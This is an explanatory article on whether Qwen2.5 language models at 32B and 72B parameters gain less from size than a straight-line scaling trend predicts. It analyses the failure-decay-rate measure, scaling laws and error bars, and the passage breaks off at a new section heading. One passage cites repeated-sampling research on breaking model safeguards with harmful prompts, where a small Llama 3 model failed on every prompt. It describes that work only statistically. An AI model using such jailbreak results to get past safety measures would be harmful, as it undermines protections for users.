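# Do Language Models Gain Less From Size at 32B and 72B Parameters? Evidence, Explanations and Consequences for Forecasts

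## What does it mean for capability to grow more slowly than a straight line predicts?

In February 2025, Jingtao Zhan and colleagues scored the Qwen2.5 language models on how well they rank right answers above wrong ones, with a higher score for fewer wrong answers ranked ahead of the right one. Scores rose with model size, but on several tasks the largest models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, fell below the straight line that the smaller models had roughly followed. If the shortfall is real and continues, anyone who extends that line to much larger models will overestimate their scores.

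Forecasters do extend such lines. Zhan and colleagues extended theirs to 10²⁶ parameters, on the optimistic assumption that better data and training methods would bring large models back up to the line. Developers are also about to spend much more on scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and plausible outcomes range from a plateau in capabilities to rapid acceleration, with little agreement among experts on which is most likely. Part of the disagreement is over how much each further increase in size improves capability.

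### Models, tokens and loss

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that training sets. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 72B model has 72 billion. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able".

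At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Loss is the average error of these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Better models have a lower loss but a higher failure decay rate, the score that Zhan and colleagues use, so improvement in that score appears as an upward slope.

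Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling the parameters while training on the same text doubles the compute.

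Developers often release a model family, which is the same basic design trained at several sizes. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs from 0.5B to 72B parameters, a 144-fold range, or slightly more than seven doublings. Comparing models within a family removes most of the design differences between one company's models and another's. The models may still differ in ways other than size, because companies build families for users rather than as controlled experiments.

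### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to measurements in order to relate a model's performance to its size, its training data or its compute. The idea is older than today's language models. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace it to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1994, and by 2017 researchers at Baidu had found the same regularity in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues made it central to language models. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, where data was plentiful, loss L depended on the number of parameters N as

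L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the model size N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling cuts the loss by roughly 5%, whatever the starting size.

The proviso about data matters because Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns whenever either the model or the dataset grew while the other stayed fixed. They estimated that a model eight times larger needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty. How straight the line looks can also depend on which parameters are counted. They left out those in the embedding tables, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, because including them blurred the trend.

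For these reasons *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a quantified law, and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude upward a law stays accurate. Only 13 of the 51 trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters, and the largest model in each paper ranged from 10 million to around 7 billion parameters. Models of 32B and 72B are thus larger than those used in most of the fitting, and there is no strong prior reason to expect the line to hold or fail at those sizes.

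### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplying by the same factor rather than adding the same amount, so the step from 1B to 2B is as wide as the step from 32B to 64B. A power law, y = c × x^k, is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, because taking logarithms gives log y = log c + k log x. The slope k determines the percentage by which y changes each time x doubles.

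In a hypothetical example, an 8B model scores 1.000. In one case, the score rises by 5% with every doubling of model size. In the other, the gain shrinks from 5% to 4% to 3% over three successive doublings.

| Model size | Score with a steady 5% gain | Score with a gain of 5%, then 4%, then 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 16B | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 32B | 1.103 | 1.092 |
| 64B | 1.158 | 1.125 |

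With both axes logarithmic, the steady score follows a straight line of slope 0.070. The other score starts at the same slope, then flattens to 0.057 and 0.043. At 64B the gap between them is still under 3%, which would be easy to miss on a chart or mistake for noise, but it widens as models grow. Over seven further doublings, a gain of 5% per doubling compounds to 41%, while a gain that stays at 3% compounds to 23%.

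People describe this kind of pattern loosely as "diminishing returns", and the phrase covers three statements that need separating.

One meaning is that performance is sublinear in size, so doubling the parameters less than doubles performance. This is true of nearly every scaling law, including those that supporters of scaling cite. The steady score in the table gains 0.050 from the 8 billion parameters added between 8B and 16B, and 0.055 from the 32 billion added between 32B and 64B, so the gain per billion parameters falls by almost three quarters. Doubling the score would take about 14 doublings of size, or roughly 19,000 times as many parameters. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same point about compute. On the best-known chart from Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute.

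Slower growth can also mean that performance follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each doubling of model size raises performance by the same percentage. This trend is sublinear whenever the line's slope is below 1. Forecasters like it because it is regular.

The stronger claim, made about the largest Qwen2.5 models, is that their performance is sub-log-linear, meaning that each doubling of size brings a smaller percentage gain than the last. Performance still rises, but it falls further and further below the straight line.

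Slowing gains are easily confused with a shortfall from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Zhan and colleagues describe improvement in question answering as sublinear in model size, yet when they plot the scores on logarithmic axes, two of the question-answering tests are among the tasks whose points lie closest to a straight line. Both observations can be correct, because a straight line with a shallow slope on those axes looks like a strong slowdown when gains are measured per billion parameters added. Only the shortfall from the line affects whether extending it will mislead a forecaster.

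They use "log-linear" for a chart on which both axes are logarithmic, but the term usually means that only one axis is. A score that rises from 1.00 to 1.05 to 1.10 to 1.15 with each doubling of size forms a straight line when only the size axis is logarithmic. Its percentage gains shrink from 5.0% to 4.8% to 4.5%, so it bends slightly downward when both axes are logarithmic. "Straight-line trend" here always means a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

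### Slowdown, plateau and ceiling

In a slowdown, larger models still do better, by a smaller percentage each time. That is all Zhan and colleagues report for Qwen2.5.

A plateau is a stretch over which extra scale brings no measurable gain, and it may end as soon as developers change something else. In the Baidu study *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained translation models of two fixed sizes, 17 million and 48 million parameters, on larger and larger portions of a German-to-English dataset. Each model's error followed a power law plus a constant, the form that earlier theory predicts for a model running out of capacity. Further improvement then requires a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues found that, on a small fixed dataset, making models bigger eventually stopped helping, and further improvement required more data.

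A ceiling is a value that no amount of model size, data or compute can pass. For loss, where lower is better, the limit is a floor called the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would make some errors. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from their trend at the upper end of the range they tested, but they noted that performance "must flatten out eventually" before loss reached zero.

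A limit of this kind can bend a curve long before the curve gets near it. A widely used formula, which Li and colleagues set beside Kaplan's, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and the remaining terms are the error due to limited size and limited data. Suppose that E is 1.5 and that the rest of the loss starts at 1.0 and falls by a fifth with each doubling. Total loss then goes 2.50, 2.30, 2.14, 2.01, which are drops of 8%, 7% and 6%. The reducible part follows a flawless power law throughout, and the total still bends. Forethought points out that loss against compute is not quite straight on logarithmic axes in the 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling than a power law. A fixed floor would be enough to produce such a curve.

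But a curve can bend without approaching a limit. Caballero and colleagues proposed a broken power law, made of straight segments on logarithmic axes with smooth changes of slope between them. In their equation, one constant sets the value that performance could never pass even at infinite scale, and separate constants set where each change of slope happens and how large it is. After a break, performance can follow a new, shallower line indefinitely. In their tests, this form extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 75% of language tasks, which suggests that changes of slope are an ordinary feature of these curves. They concede that, with enough segments, it can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to a bend does little to explain its cause.

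A short slowdown is not enough to tell whether growth will eventually stop. The four points in the table for the invented score fit either outcome equally well. After gains of 5%, 4% and 3%, later gains might hold at 3%, and the score would reach 1.193 at 256B and keep rising. Or they might fall to 2%, 1% and then zero, and the score would stop rising at 1.159, about what the straight line predicts for 64B.

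The line can bend for smaller models too. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 400 models with between 20 million and 7 billion parameters and found that gains slowed as scale increased, a pattern it calls sub-scaling. It attributes the slowdown to redundant training data and a poor balance between model size and data. In its experiments, a badly chosen learning rate or batch size hurt performance from the beginning of training but did not make gains fade with scale, so it lowered the whole line without bending it.

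### Four candidate explanations

The slowdown may have occurred because the largest Qwen2.5 models had too little training data for their size, which would leave many of their extra parameters undertrained. Training methods that work well for small models may not teach large ones all they could learn. The tasks or this kind of model may also have an intrinsic limit that better data or training would not remove. Or the slowdown may come from the measure itself, if the failure decay rate flattens while the models keep improving at the same pace.

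## How does the study turn failures into a score?

Zhan and colleagues call their test the Survival Game, after natural selection, in which a species dies out if it doesn't find a solution within a limited number of tries. A system attempts a task until it succeeds, and its failure count is the number of wrong attempts before that. The count varies from question to question, so the researchers treat it as a random variable X, where P(X = x) is the probability that the system fails exactly x times.

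The study focuses mainly on the tail of this distribution, the rare questions on which the count is very large. Suppose two systems each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly at the first attempt. On the remaining ten, the first system finds the answer within a few more tries, while the second needs thousands. Their accuracy is the same, but a user could leave only the first to correct its own mistakes.

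The failure decay rate measures how quickly the tail thins out. It is the exponent a in the power law P(X = x) ∝ x^−a, where ∝ means "is proportional to". A failure count of 100 is 100 times rarer than a count of 10 at a rate of 2, and 1,000 times rarer at a rate of 3.

### Why the thresholds are 2 and 3

The study grades a system by whether the mean and variance of its failure count are finite. The mean is the sum of each count x multiplied by its probability, which is proportional to x^−a. The mean is therefore proportional to the sum of x^(1−a) over all x, which is finite only if a is above 2.

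To see why, we can group the counts into bands that double in width (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7 and so on). Each band has twice as many counts as the previous one, and those counts are about twice as large and 2^−a times as probable. Each band therefore adds about 2 × 2 × 2^−a, or 2^(2−a), times as much to the mean as the one before. This ratio is about 0.71 when a is 2.5, so the total approaches a finite limit, but it is 1.23 when a is 1.7, so the total grows without limit. The variance depends on the squares of the counts, which doubles the ratio, so it is finite only if a is above 3.

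| Level | Failure decay rate | Mean failure count | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 2 or below | Infinite | Infinite |
| Capable | Above 2, up to 3 | Finite | Infinite |
| Autonomous | Above 3 | Finite | Finite |

Zhan and colleagues describe what each level means in practice. A system at the Limited Level may never find answers by trial and error. A system at the Capable Level can find them in principle, but its number of failures varies so much that someone has to supervise it. A system at the Autonomous Level finds answers reliably enough to train on its own successes and improve without outside help.

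Every real failure count is finite, because every real list of candidate answers is finite. The study treats a count as infinite when it approaches the number of guesses needed to try every possibility blindly. This idealisation is reasonable, because at low decay rates the mean count depends on the length of the list. At a decay rate of 1.7, about the best the study found for image models on its harder vision tasks, the mean count among questions with at least one failure would be about 12 with 1,000 candidates, 50 with 100,000 and 200 with 10 million. At a decay rate of 3.5, the mean is about 1.2 for all three lists.

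### Counting failures from a ranking

The systems in the study score every candidate answer. Zhan and colleagues sort the candidates from highest score to lowest and treat this as the order in which the system would try them, instead of having it make thousands of attempts. The failure count is the reference answer's position in the list minus one.

This way of counting is natural for some tasks. A search engine ranks documents, each document is a complete answer, and a user going down the list reads the wrong ones before reaching a right one. The study applies the same rule to image classification and to recommending products, films and games, so that very different systems are on one scale.

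Language models rank tokens, and most answers are longer than one token, so Zhan and colleagues score the model one word at a time. They give it the question and the start of a human-written answer, score its prediction of the next word, then add the true word and repeat. For tests of general writing, they score only words that follow a long stretch of text, such as 1,000 words or more, so that the model has enough context.

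Suppose that the human text reads "The meeting moved to Thursday because the room was unavailable", and that the model has seen everything up to "was". An invented ranking might begin like this:

| Position | Candidate | Failures before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | booked | 0 |
| 2 | already | 1 |
| 3 | too | 2 |
| 4 | unavailable | 3 |
| 5 | flooded | 4 |

The reference word, "unavailable", is in fourth place, so the failure count is 3. The study then gives the model "unavailable" instead of its top-ranked word, "booked", and the model ranks candidates for the next position. The study collects these counts over thousands of positions and measures the tail of their distribution.

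Ranking is much more practical than sampling real attempts, because a single run of the model yields the whole list, however far down the reference appears. Sampling quickly requires a lot of computation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used 10,000 samples per problem to establish the true success rates against which it tested its forecasts.

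Ranking also never gives the model a higher failure count than it would average by drawing tokens at random, according to its own probabilities, until it hit the reference. If the reference token has probability p, at most 1/p tokens can be at least as probable, so the failure count is at most 1/p − 1, which is the average for random draws. For a token with a probability of 1%, the failure count is at most 99, while random draws would average 99 failures, partly because they can pick the same wrong token more than once.

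### One reference answer in place of many

In the example, "booked" is a good way to finish the sentence, but it counts as a failure. In its original form, the Survival Game stops at the first correct answer. Checking every attempt would often take too much work (Zhan and colleagues give the example of long mathematical proofs), so the practical version stops only at the reference answer. Because the reference answer is correct, the practical version never counts fewer failures than the original would. Zhan and colleagues state this as a theorem.

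An upper bound on each count does not determine the exponent, however. The exponent would stay the same if waiting for a single reference multiplied every count by the same factor. For example, if every count became five times as large, P(X = x) would become proportional to (x/5)^−a, which is x^−a multiplied by a constant. On logarithmic axes, the line would shift without changing slope.

This reasoning requires the counts to follow a power law and the stretch to be about the same for easy and hard questions. The theorem guarantees neither, and a constant stretch is implausible in ordinary prose. Almost any writer would put "Council" after "the United Nations Security", so the stretch there is zero, but dozens of words could follow "the room was". If 21 continuations were equally good, even a perfect model could not single out the one the human chose. That reference would rank eleventh on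 average, for a failure count of 10. The study therefore counts some of the unpredictability of text as failure, and no increase in model size would remove it.

There is some evidence that a single reference solution can still be a useful stand-in. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They measured how often each model reached the right answer within up to 10,000 full attempts, and separately the probability it assigned to one reference solution. The two measures were closely related. The fitted relationship barely changed even when they built it from models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the one they wanted to predict, and its forecasts were about as good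 as those based on compute.

This supports the idea that a model's closeness to one good answer reflects its ability to find any good answer, at least where answers are definitely right or wrong. But it is weaker evidence than Zhan and colleagues need, because the comparison used the probability of a complete solution, whereas the Survival Game uses the rank of single tokens. The largest model in the comparison was also well below 32B parameters.

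### Fitting the exponent

On logarithmic axes, the distribution of failure counts is roughly a straight line only between 10 and 100. Below 10 it curves, getting steeper as the count rises, and above 100 the points scatter because such large counts are rare. Zhan and colleagues therefore fit a power law to counts between 10 and 100 and use its exponent as the failure decay rate. They checked the fit on Wikipedia text, code and general web text, with models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and found R² values (the share of variation that the line accounts for) very close to 1.

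So the score comes from a range where a power law fits the data well. But many curves look straight over a single factor of ten, and the study's own data bend just below that range. Since the slope is shallower at small counts, including them would probably have lowered the scores. The definition of the test has no adjustable settings, as Zhan and colleagues say, but the choice of 10 to 100 is a setting in practice.

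The score also ignores the top ten places in the ranking, where a good model puts most of its correct answers, so an improvement from second place to first has no direct effect on it. Two models have the same failure decay rate if their failure counts fall at the same pace between ranks 10 and 100, even if one ranks the reference outside the top ten at 20% of positions and the other at 5%.

A fit from 10 to 100 failures suits some tasks badly. MMLU-Pro, for example, is a multiple-choice test with ten options, so a model that ranks only option letters at the top can have at most nine failures. A count of 10 or more means that the model ranked at least one non-option above the right letter. The fit would therefore leave out every case where the model ranked only wrong options above the right one.

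The levels have a more basic difficulty, because whether a mean is finite depends on how the tail behaves at arbitrarily large counts, and the fit stops at 100. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) gives a related result for tests with a fixed number of attempts per problem. Even with an unlimited supply of problems, results from n attempts leave a range of possible success rates for any larger number of attempts. A forecaster can narrow that range only by assuming a shape for the distribution of difficulty. The Survival Game avoids the strict form of this problem because rankings do provide large counts. But Zhan and colleagues leave those counts out of the fit, so they also assume the shape of the tail beyond 100.

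### The check on handwritten digits

To support the claim that the score tracks real ability, the researchers ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained three kinds of classifier. A linear classifier treats the image as a flat list of pixels and computes a weighted sum for each digit. A multilayer perceptron starts from the same list but adds layers with non-linear steps between them. A convolutional network detects local patterns and combines them into larger shapes, which suits image data. The researchers ran each classifier with ten random seeds and averaged the resulting distributions.

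The linear classifier fell in the Limited region and the multilayer perceptron in the Capable region, while the convolutional network came close to the Autonomous region. Zhan and colleagues conclude that systems that model their task better score higher.

The order is what anyone familiar with these designs would expect, as any useful measure's must be. But the experiment is weak validation for the language results. There are only ten digits, so no failure count can exceed nine, and the mean and variance must be finite and small. Every count also lies below the 10-to-100 range that the study later uses for language models. The experiment shows that the distribution of failure counts falls off faster for better classifiers, but not whether an exponent fitted between 10 and 100 tracks the ability of a 72B language model.

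### Next tokens and whole attempts

In the Survival Game, the study replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. A model writing an answer by itself has to continue from its own mistakes, so the study's method can make it look better than it is. If a model ranks the right token first 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of writing a 200-token solution without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%.

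The same procedure can make a model look worse than it is, because it counts different wording, or a different route to the right result, as failure. So the failure decay rate for language is best read as a measure of how well a model follows a particular human text. Zhan and colleagues go further and interpret it as the number of attempts a model would need to solve the task.

The difference between these readings probably explains why models were far from the Capable Level on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K in English and CMath in Chinese, yet approached it on mathematics competition problems. Zhan and colleagues infer that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and that this is a significant difference between human and artificial intelligence.

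For the school problems, the reference answer was a number, usually of one or two digits. The prompt gave several worked examples to show the required format, then the question, and the model had to rank the correct number immediately, apparently with no chance to write out its working first. For the competition problems, the reference answer was usually a full solution or proof, and the model received all the preceding human reasoning before predicting each token.

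Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues describe GSM8K as a test of multi-step reasoning, which fits poorly with the idea that it tests simple sums. A person who had to answer such a problem instantly would also do badly, and might do quite well at guessing the next symbol in a written proof. The surprising result therefore probably comes from the format of the test, and comparing scores between tasks requires care. The bend comes from comparing models of different sizes on the same task, which is safer because the format is the same for all of them.

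### Power laws in repeated attempts

Other researchers have counted failures directly, by letting models make many whole attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Their results are the best outside support for the study's approach, because they show that heavy tails are not just a by-product of ranking tokens. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts often falls as k^−α, and they report that α is usually below 1. The probability of succeeding after exactly k failures is the drop in the unsolved share between attempts k and k+1, which is proportional to k^−(α+1). An α below 1 therefore corresponds to a failure decay rate below 2, the Limited Level, and Meir and colleagues likewise conclude that the mean number of attempts is infinite.

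Such a power law is surprising at first, because repeated attempts at a single problem should produce a faster decline. If a model has a fixed probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential decline problem by problem, using Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems and attempts to break the safeguards of leading models with 159 harmful prompts. The power law appears when failures are averaged over a whole test, because a small number of nearly impossible problems slow the decline. The paper proved that average failures fall as k^−b if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, and under mild conditions only if it is.

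For example, suppose the success probabilities in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. The failure decay rate is 2, which is the edge of the Limited Level. The mean number of failures across the test is infinite, even though the mean is finite for every problem with a success probability above zero.

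In these terms, a system passes the Capable threshold if halving the success probability that counts as "nearly impossible" cuts the number of nearly impossible problems by more than half. It reaches the Autonomous Level if the same halving cuts the number by more than three quarters. If nearly impossible problems are rarer still, failures fall faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the precise condition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe a real case in which attackers could get past the safeguards of one small Llama 3 model on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no heavy tail to produce a power law.

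The exponent therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Removing a few nearly impossible questions could move the same model to a higher level. Zhan and colleagues instead explain their power laws with a theory that human tasks are in a critical state, where small changes to a question can transform the answer. The work on repeated sampling shows that an uneven spread of difficulty is enough to produce a power law.

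An infinite mean rules out working alone only if the system keeps at each problem until it solves it. Meir and colleagues prove that, given a large supply of problems, a system that moves on after every failure and comes back later needs a finite number of attempts per solved problem on average, whatever the value of α. A coding agent at the Limited Level could do useful work this way if it had a long list of bugs.

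The failure decay rate stays the same when every failure count shrinks by the same factor, and this is its most important property for understanding the bend. Suppose a larger model doubles its chance of success on every hard problem. It now needs half as many attempts as before, and with α at 0.7, the share of problems left unsolved after any large number of attempts falls by 38%. The exponent stays the same because the whole line shifts without changing its slope. The failure decay rate rises only if the larger model improves most on the problems where it was weakest, so the score can level off while the model continues to make fewer mistakes.

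## What did the study find at 32B and 72B?

Zhan and colleagues studied the effect of size using seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters. They fitted one failure decay rate for each model on each language task, then plotted the rates against model size on logarithmic axes. They chose Qwen2.5 because its models were among the best available for their size, and they ran nothing above 72B because they lacked the computing resources.

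The study identifies the models only as the "Qwen2.5 series" and doesn't specify whether they were base or instruction-tuned versions. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests. The models were probably base models, because the test consists of continuing human text and the prompts included worked examples to show the answer format, a common way of getting answers from base models. The choice could affect the bend, since instruction tuning changes the probabilities a model gives to tokens and may not change them equally at every size.

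### Where the curve bends

Together, the points lie roughly on a straight line, and they fit it best on coding tasks and on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions with answers a few words long. On the other tasks, the curve begins to bend downward as models get larger. Zhan and colleagues do not name these tasks, but their forecasts from the same models also cover mathematics, law, patents, medical and academic papers, and general web text.

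The tasks with the straightest trends include both high and low scores. Decay rates on coding are close to 2, the threshold for the Capable Level, while those on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are far below it. This is evidence against the explanation that the bend occurs because the measure flattens at high scores, since coding should then be among the first tasks to bend.

### The warning and the optimistic reading

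Zhan and colleagues first treat the bend as real. They write that with current training techniques, making models larger will bring sub-log-linear improvement. If this continues, "we would seriously overestimate the performance" of larger models by extending the straight line.

Zhan and colleagues then suggest, in what they call an optimistic perspective, that current data and training methods are good enough to keep small models on the line, but not models of 32B or 72B. On this view, breakthroughs in training could bring large models back to the line. They adopt this view for their forecasts, including the one that reaches 10²⁶ parameters.

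Both readings treat the bend as a real effect of size. The second, optimistic reading also proposes a cause, but the study doesn't test it. Testing it would require training large models on more data or with different methods, and the researchers measured models that Alibaba had already trained. The optimistic reading also assumes that models normally follow the straight line and that the largest ones depart from it. The same seven points could instead come from a curve that bends gently throughout and looks straight at the lower end because that stretch is short.

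### Slowing gains in question answering

Earlier in the paper, Zhan and colleagues report that question answering improves a lot between 0.5B and 16B parameters and more slowly after that. Any sublinear trend slows with size, so this does not by itself imply a bend.

The earlier comparison covers four models from different families. Qwen2.5 has no 16B model, so the 16B point must be DeepSeek V2 16B. That is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size is hard to compare with that of a Qwen2.5 model.

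The step from 0.5B to 16B is also much longer than the step from 16B to 72B, at five doublings compared with just over two. On a straight line with a slope of 0.03, the first step would raise the score by 11% and the second by 4.6%. The comparison also includes MMLU-Pro, which is not among the tasks that Zhan and colleagues identify as following a straight line.

### Older and newer model families

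The paper has two versions. The first calls the test the Intelligence Test. The second renames it the Survival Game and adds a comparison across model families, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Mistral. Newer models score higher than older ones of the same size. Both versions make the same forecasts, with models large enough for the Autonomous Level becoming feasible in 30 to 70 years.

The comparison gives the optimistic reading some support, because something other than size has raised the decay rate, and better data and training methods are the obvious candidates. But a newer family could score higher at every size while its line still bends in the same place. The newer families' lines would also need to be straighter to show that better training removes the bend.

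Comparing models across families is also a poor way to measure the effect of size. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which investigated why small language-model agents repeat an action they have just seen fail, found that models of similar size from different sources could differ widely, so it based its conclusions about size on comparisons within families. For the same reason, the evidence for the bend comes from the seven Qwen2.5 models, and the other families can add little to it.

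### How large the shortfall can be

The forecasts show how steep the lines are. Zhan and colleagues estimate that the line reaches a decay rate of 3 at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and at about 10²⁶ for general English web text. If the web-text line is between 1 and 2 at 72B, it rises by only 1% to 3% between 32B and 72B. For a structured task such as coding, with the line between 1.7 and 2 at 72B, the rise is 2% to 3%.

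So the evidence at the top of the range consists of very small differences. The table shows a hypothetical task with a slope of 0.03, roughly the slope for coding or competition mathematics. In one column the slope stays constant, and in the other it halves after 14B.

| Model size | Decay rate on a straight line | Decay rate if the slope halves after 14B | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0 |
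| 1.5B | 1.550 | 1.550 | 0 |
| 3B | 1.583 | 1.583 | 0 |
| 7B | 1.624 | 1.624 | 0 |
| 14B | 1.658 | 1.658 | 0 |
| 32B | 1.699 | 1.678 | 1.2% |
| 72B | 1.741 | 1.699 | 2.4% |

Halving the slope is a severe slowdown, but it lowers the score at 72B by only 0.042. A straight line fitted to all seven values in the bent column still has an R² of 0.98. The points can therefore bend and still "approximately follow a straight line", as Zhan and colleagues put it.

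The seven model sizes span 2.16 orders of magnitude. The step from 32B to 72B covers 0.35 of these, and the range from 14B to 72B covers 0.71. The evidence for the bend therefore comes from the last one or two points on each curve.

Seven data points is a small number, but not an unusual one. According to Li and colleagues, scaling studies that disclose how many data points they fitted used from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. The precision of each point relative to the effect researchers are looking for matters more than the number of points.

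### Error bars

Each decay rate is estimated from a limited number of failure counts. For a rate of about 1.7, a fit to 1,000 counts between 10 and 100 has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 3%, which is larger than the shortfall at 72B in the table. Reducing the standard error to 1% takes about 9,000 counts in that range. Long texts can supply that many because every token yields a count, but short-answer tests often yield too few. For example, the standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, each with a short number as its answer, and only some of the resulting counts fall between 10 and 100.

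The high R² values that Zhan and colleagues report for their fits do not remove this uncertainty. If a fit used one point for each of the 91 whole numbers from 10 to 100, and the points scattered independently, an R² of 0.99 would still leave a standard error of about 1% in the slope.

If all seven rates in the bent column had independent errors of 1%, the gap between the 72B score and a prediction from the five smaller models would have a standard error of about 1.6%. The actual gap, 2.4%, would be about 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually look for at least two, so even a halving of the slope would be hard to tell from chance on a single task.

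The comparison is probably somewhat better than this, because all the models were presumably tested on the same questions. An unusually hard passage raises every model's failure count, so part of the error cancels out when sizes are compared. The same downward bend also appears on several tasks with different texts, which is the best evidence that it is real, because random errors in the test data would be unlikely to produce this agreement.

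But the tasks are not independent tests of the effect of size, because the same seven models appear in all of them. If the 72B model's training went slightly worse than usual for reasons unrelated to its size, its scores could fall below the line on many tasks at once. Detecting this would require several training runs at each size rather than more test questions, and repeated runs at 72B are far too expensive for most researchers.

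Studies of small models can use a stricter design. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), which studied models that reason by generating image frames, used five training runs at each size. It fitted power laws to models with 7.6 million to 130 million parameters and used them to predict the error of a 458-million-parameter model. The measured error was 2% below the prediction on text tasks and 8% above it on a curve-tracing task.

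Those predictions are good for such steep laws, which implied that the error would fall by about 35% between 130 million and 458 million parameters. But a prediction that was off by 8% would be useless for judging the bend in Qwen2.5, because the whole expected gain from 32B to 72B is around 2% or 3%.

### Testing for a curve

A second check would compare a straight line with a curve that has one more adjustable constant. The curve will fit the points at least as well as the line, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the constant. With seven points, a standard statistical test at the 5% level requires the curve to remove about two thirds of the squared scatter around the line. Seven points are too few for more flexible curves. A broken power law like the one Caballero and colleagues proposed has six adjustable constants with a single break, only one fewer than the number of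 points.

Researchers could also refit the line, leaving out one model at a time. If the bend disappeared without the 72B model, it would depend on a single training run. If it remained, the 32B model would show it too, and the case for a real effect of size would be stronger.

*Feedback That Backfires* fits a line to results from six models and estimates that agents would stop repeating failed actions at 37.6B parameters. The estimate ranges from 20B to 79B depending on which model is left out, and the paper reports the 37.6B figure only to argue against relying on it.

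The 0.5B model has more influence on a straight-line fit than the 72B model does, because the gap between 0.5B and 1.5B is the widest of the six, at 0.48 on a log10 scale. If the 0.5B model scored unusually low, the line through the small models would be too steep and the large models would seem to fall short of it. Li and colleagues note that the smallest models in a scaling study can be outliers that researchers may need to drop.

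How researchers count parameters also affects this end of the curve. Embedding tables take up a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out would move the 0.5B point further left than the 72B point. This would make the lower part of the curve shallower and the bend slightly smaller.

Zhan and colleagues' evidence for the bend is the shape of the plotted points. They describe no error bars for their decay rates, no test of whether a curve fits better than a line and no refit with a model left out. The pattern is worth investigating further, and it is unlikely to be pure chance because the tasks agree. But the evidence doesn't establish how strong the bend is, what size it starts at or whether it would continue beyond 72B.

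### Attempts to repeat the measurement

No other group appears to have repeated the decay-rate measurement on Qwen2.5 or tried it on another model family with sizes both above and below 32B. The closest later work is *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025), which also ranks tokens. It measures how often the correct token is among a model's top k choices, and finds that this improves with size as a power law when k is 1, 10, 50 or 100. The fits for k = 10, 50 and 100 have an R² of at least 0.97 on every dataset.

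This result shows that rankings improve regularly with size, but it does not rule out the bend. The bent column in the table has an R² of 0.98, so a slowdown of that size could go unnoticed in fits this close. The two measures also differ, since a larger model can put more correct tokens in its top 10 without raising its decay rate.

The same kind of data could yield a rough decay rate, however. The difference between the top-10 and top-50 results is the share of tokens with 10 to 49 failures, and the difference between the top-50 and top-100 results is the share with 50 to 99. Comparing the two shares gives an estimate of how quickly the share of tokens falls as the number of failures rises, over nearly the same range that Zhan and colleagues used. Repeating their study directly would also be simple, because they have released their code and anyone can download the Qwen2.5 models. Researchers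 could add the missing error bars by repeatedly resampling the test texts and refitting the rates, without training anything.

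## Do other measurements in the same size range show flattening?

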